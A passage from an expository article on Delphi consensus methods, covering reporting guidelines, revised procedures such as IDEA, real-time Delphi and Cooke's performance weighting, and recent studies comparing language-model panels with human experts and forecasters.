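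Several groups have written checklists to make such choices visible. Palliative care researchers published CREDES in 2017. Two broader guidelines followed in 2024, ACCORD for all consensus methods in biomedicine and DELPHISTAR for Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. To find possible items for ACCORD, van Zuuren, Logullo and colleagues (2022), in *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology*, searched the literature on how well researchers report these methods. A Delphi panel then helped choose the final items, and DELPHISTAR also came from a Delphi study. The guidelines therefore reflect what specialists agree a report should contain, rather than evidence that following them makes a panel more accurate.

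It is too early to say how much guidelines have changed Delphi studies. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (2025) describes no Delphi guideline as widely adopted. Some researchers follow them, however. For *Publisher preferences for a journal transparency tool* (2025), the researchers used the ACCORD checklist, registered their protocol publicly and shared the anonymised votes from the first two rounds. Readers can use shared votes to test a different definition of consensus, and a registered protocol can show whether the researchers changed their original definition.

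Of the 86 papers reviewed in *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, 81 gave criteria for consensus, but only 16 gave a rule for ending the study. Anonymity and controlled feedback are two of Dalkey's three defining features, yet only 26 papers clearly guaranteed the panelists' anonymity and only six clearly described controlled feedback. The reviewers also scored the papers against the DELPHISTAR guideline, but many were probably published before it, so the scores are more useful as a baseline than as a test of the guideline. In a smaller review, *Delphi technique in plastic surgery research priority setting*, six of seven studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

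Better reporting can at least answer Sackman's complaint that anonymity leaves nobody accountable. A report can name the panelists without revealing who gave which answer. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* (2026) recommends naming the experts if they consent, and suggests listing their qualifications, partly to disclose conflicts of interest. Such disclosure could have shown readers of the asbestos study which panelists had worked for the industry.

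## Trials of revised procedures

### A rank instead of a median

Delphi's usual feedback gives every panelist the same number to move towards. Dalkey's alternative was to show each panelist only the percentile of their own answer. On the port panel, A would learn that the other four had all given longer times than A's 6 weeks, but not that the median was 14. A would have to think about ports to decide how much to raise the estimate.

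In RAND's 1970 test, Dalkey and colleagues found that percentile feedback gave no gain in accuracy over the usual feedback. This isn't very surprising, because convergence alone doesn't change the median. Removing the target that panelists converge on therefore does little for the median's accuracy. Percentile feedback might still slow the convergence that makes a panel look too certain, but comparing accuracy can't show whether it does.

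### Talking between two private estimates

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion to Delphi. Panelists research a question, answer it privately, see their group's anonymous answers and discuss them by email, online or face to face. They then answer again in private, and the facilitator uses a formula to combine the second answers. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings that remain after an exchange of questionnaires, and the private second answer protects people from pressure to conform. Anonymity is weaker than in Delphi, because people may reveal their estimates when they argue for them.

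Panelists give a lowest and a highest plausible value before their best estimate, so that the best estimate doesn't anchor the range. They also state how confident they are that the range contains the true value. The facilitator then widens or narrows each range so that all the ranges have the same confidence level.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a 2016 trial about the Great Barrier Reef. Fifty-eight people in eight groups completed both rounds, predicting quantities such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef. The researchers could later check 13 of the answers, and they used a logarithmic error score from 0 to about 0.3. Averaging the first answers cut the typical score from 0.042 for individuals to 0.032 for groups, and the second round cut it to 0.027. About two-thirds of the total gain therefore came from averaging the answers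 people gave before any discussion.

The rest may not all be due to discussion, because no group revised its answers without a discussion. The facilitator also reworded two ambiguous questions between rounds. During the discussion, one participant corrected an answer of 60 starfish per survey tow to 0.6; the true figure was 0.14. Catching such mistakes is useful, but a facilitator could also do it by asking about odd answers. Typically, 67 percent of the changes individuals made to their best estimates were improvements, compared with only 52 percent of the changes in the group averages.

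IDEA's treatment of uncertainty is more promising. The typical group's 80 percent ranges contained the truth on 9 of the 13 questions in round one and 10 in round two, close to the ideal, and they didn't get narrower. A group's range is the average of its members' ranges, so unlike an interquartile range, it doesn't shrink merely because their best estimates converge. But calibration improved by only one question. Pooling all 58 people into one group gave a final error score of 0.029, no better than the small groups.

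IDEA's developers had already used it for geopolitical forecasts, in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) report that IDEA did well against both a plain average and a prediction market. Some of the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers warn that the study may have been too small to detect important effects.

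### Delphi without rounds

Real-time Delphi replaces rounds with a website to reduce the long waits between questionnaires. Panelists log in when they like, answer a question and immediately see the current median, the interquartile range and the panel's reasons. They can return and change their answers until the facilitator closes the study. Murray Turoff ran an early computer version in the 1970s, and Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease described the modern form in 2006.

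The risk is that the first people to answer set the target for everyone else. Suppose the port engineers log in once each, and the fourth and fifth move halfway to the current median before leaving. If the order is A, B, C, D, E, their final answers are 6, 10, 14, 15 and 31 weeks. If the order is E, D, C, B, A, they are 50, 20, 14, 15 and about 12. The engineers start with the same opinions in both cases, but the mean is 15 weeks in the first and 22 in the second. The median changes only from 14 to 15, which is another reason to prefer it.

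Heiko von der Gracht and colleagues compared real-time studies with conventional ones and found similar results. This is reassuring about the final figures, but it doesn't isolate the effect of early answers. To do that, researchers would have to start copies of the same study with different early answers. Lev Muchnik and colleagues ran a similar experiment outside Delphi in 2013, giving randomly chosen comments on a news website a single positive vote as soon as they appeared. Those comments ended up with ratings 25 percent higher on average. The effect on experts' estimates could be smaller, because voting on comments is a matter of taste.

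A facilitator can reduce the risk by hiding the summary from each panelist until they have answered, and by saving everyone's first answer. The median of those first answers shows what the panel thought before any feedback.

### Weighting by test questions

Dalkey gave all panelists equal weight because he assumed that nobody could tell which of them knew more. Roger Cooke designed his classical model to find out by testing them. Experts answer the real questions along with test questions from their field, whose answers the facilitator knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. If an expert is well calibrated, 5 percent of the true values will fall below the range, 45 percent between its lower end and the median, 45 percent between the median and its upper end, and 5 percent above it.

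Let pᵢ be these four expected shares, sᵢ the shares actually observed, and N the number of test questions. The calibration score is

P(χ² ≥ 2N Σsᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)),

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, and experts below a chosen threshold get no weight at all.

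Three invented experts with ten test questions each show how this works:

| Expert | True values below the range | Lower part | Upper part | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| G | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.31 |
| H | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.0001 |

H's ranges missed seven of the ten true values, so the model gives H almost no weight, which seems right. But F and G differ on only one question, and if their ranges were equally narrow, F would get more than two and a half times G's weight.

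The results favor Cooke's supporters, though by less than the first comparisons suggested. Abigail Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), examined 33 studies. Weighting experts by their performance on test questions did better than equal weighting in all but one study when the same questions were used to set the weights and test the result. When they set the weights on 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting still did better in 26 studies. Chance alone would produce a result that good about once in a thousand times. However, their score multiplied calibration by the narrowness of the ranges. On the held-out questions, performance weighting gave narrower but less well calibrated ranges than equal weighting, so a user who cares mainly about calibration might still prefer equal weights.

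Hanea, McBride and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (2018) that opponents of performance weights consider stable differences between experts too hard to measure. These opponents also argue that equal weights often do about as well as more sophisticated schemes, and that different measures of performance can rank the same experts differently. The test questions used to set the weights may also fail to represent the real ones. In Brockhoff's study, bankers who did well on factual questions did not consistently do well on forecasts. In the IDEA trial on geopolitical events, where both the test questions and the target questions were forecasts, Cooke's weights improved the group's judgments.

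### Thirty copies of one model

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). Researchers have tried to save this time by replacing the panelists with language models, usually copies of one model with different job descriptions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini in 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst. These instances can substitute for 50 panelists only if they make different mistakes.

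Averaging the estimates of several copies of a language model mostly fails to cancel their errors, at least in small models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 downloadable models 529 rough-estimation questions with known answers. They averaged the logarithms of the answers, as Dalkey's theory recommends, and measured error in powers of ten. Thirty copies of a model were typically only 1.7 percent more accurate than one copy. With unbiased, independent errors of the same size, the gain would have been 74 to 79 percent. About 91 percent of the variation in error came from mistakes that all copies of a model shared on a question, which makes thirty copies equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

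When copies in teams of five could see one another's answers, two rounds of revision reduced the spread within teams by 93 percent but left the shared error unchanged. In a second set of runs, copies that saw only their own previous answers improved at least as much as copies that saw their teammates'. Their answers also spread further apart. Feedback therefore produced the agreement, while the small gain in accuracy came from trying again. Parenté and colleagues had also credited the improvement in human panels to repetition.

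Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had errors 6.6 percent lower than teams that each used only one of those models, but they were no better than the best of the five. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, so these figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the strongest models of the time. Groups of three forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament, saw one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The table shows the log loss of the group's median (the logarithmic score with its sign reversed), so lower is better.

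| Group | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the first change produced a statistically significant improvement. It was 4 percent, about the same as RAND's students achieved, though on a different measure. This result could be due to chance, since even if feedback did nothing, at least one of four independent comparisons would produce evidence this strong about 7 percent of the time. None of the models revised without seeing the others, so the gain may again have come from a second attempt. Unlike the added facts in RAND's experiments, extra information didn't significantly improve the first forecasts, but it consisted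 of a model's summaries of forecasters' comments and may not have been very useful.

Using different companies' models doesn't guarantee independence either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions, found an average correlation of 0.77, and concluded that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise". This slightly overstates the result, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who always said 0.5 would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. Still, averaging can't remove the common part of the errors, whatever causes the correlation.

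### Model panels against human forecasters

In Spiro's study, the human crowd on Metaculus was clearly more accurate than the individual models. On the 414 questions whose answers probably weren't in the models' training data, the crowd had a Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) of 0.100. The individual models scored between 0.212 and 0.248. But the crowd could follow the news, while the models had only the question, its background and what they had learned in training.

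Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, made a fairer comparison by using a prediction market's prices from the date each model's training data ended. The average of 15 models scored 0.266 on 208 questions, against 0.132 for the market at the latest of those dates. Douven also cites an earlier study in which the median of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people. Those people were volunteers in a forecasting tournament, whereas the market's traders kept reacting to one another and to the news. The earlier study also had only 31 questions, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

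Many of Douven's questions had been settled before some models' training ended, and the models did better on those. On 94 questions settled later, the plain average scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 0.5.

Douven then used 160 earlier questions to learn a weight for each model, which lowered the score on the 94 later ones to 0.241. Unlike Cooke's weights, these had almost no relation to individual accuracy and went mainly to models whose errors differed from the others'. Nine of the 15 were negative, so a high forecast from one of those models lowered the group's forecast. The result is suggestive, but the weighted forecast beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions and was barely better than always forecasting 0.5.

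Lorenz and Fritz got much better results on a narrower task. Their panels of five predicted how often AI agents succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, given the success rates of other agents. The average error was about 4 to 6 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 12 to 20 for averaging the other agents' rates. Most of this skill depended on recognising the agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the task sets, the correlation between predicted and true rates within each type of task fell to 0.30 on one set and became negative on the other two. The panels answered only once, so the study supports using models as estimators but did not test the effect of Delphi feedback.

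### Agreement with an earlier human panel

Other trials have no true answer to check against, so they measure only whether the models agree with people. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the questions from six published expert reports on subjects such as insomnia and concussion, and it reached 95 percent of the experts' conclusions. They told the model to use only evidence available before each report, but its training data may have included the conclusions, and the instruction couldn't remove their influence. Gemini also agreed in direction with six newly recruited clinicians on 95 percent of 20 statements about insomnia, but those statements came from one of the published studies.

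Lorenz and Fritz also ran full two-round studies, with models as both panelists and facilitator, and compared them with three human studies. In one of the human studies, two panels had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with an AI model's help. GPT-5.1's estimates were on average within 5 percentage points of one panel's, but the two panels differed by nearly 17, so the model could not closely match both. Both models' medians were about half the human median for how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels by 2050 under strong warming, and nobody can yet say which is more accurate.

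In the third study, about ransomware, the model panels gave much lower figures for ransom payments than the human experts. Lorenz and Fritz traced this to an ambiguous question, reworded it, and got answers much closer to the human ones. Being able to rerun a panel this way is an advantage, but it can make agreement look better than it is if researchers search for ambiguities only where the models and the humans disagree.

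*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports less favourable results. Answers from models in the role of security experts agreed only weakly with those of six human experts, and the models' answers changed when they were asked again in the same role. The human experts disagreed considerably among themselves, so there was no consensus for the models to match.

Model groups may also agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave model agents the same starting answers as people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In two comparisons designed to treat people and models alike, the model groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points. The models' consensus did not track whether they had found the puzzle's correct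 answer.

Giving a language model different job descriptions creates little real disagreement. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), answers from one model playing different experts agreed more closely than answers from different models playing the same expert. Lorenz and Fritz measured the same effect in their ransomware study. In the first round, answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between roles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models in the same role. After feedback, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. A facilitator who ran only one of the models would have seen almost complete agreement and missed most of the uncertainty.
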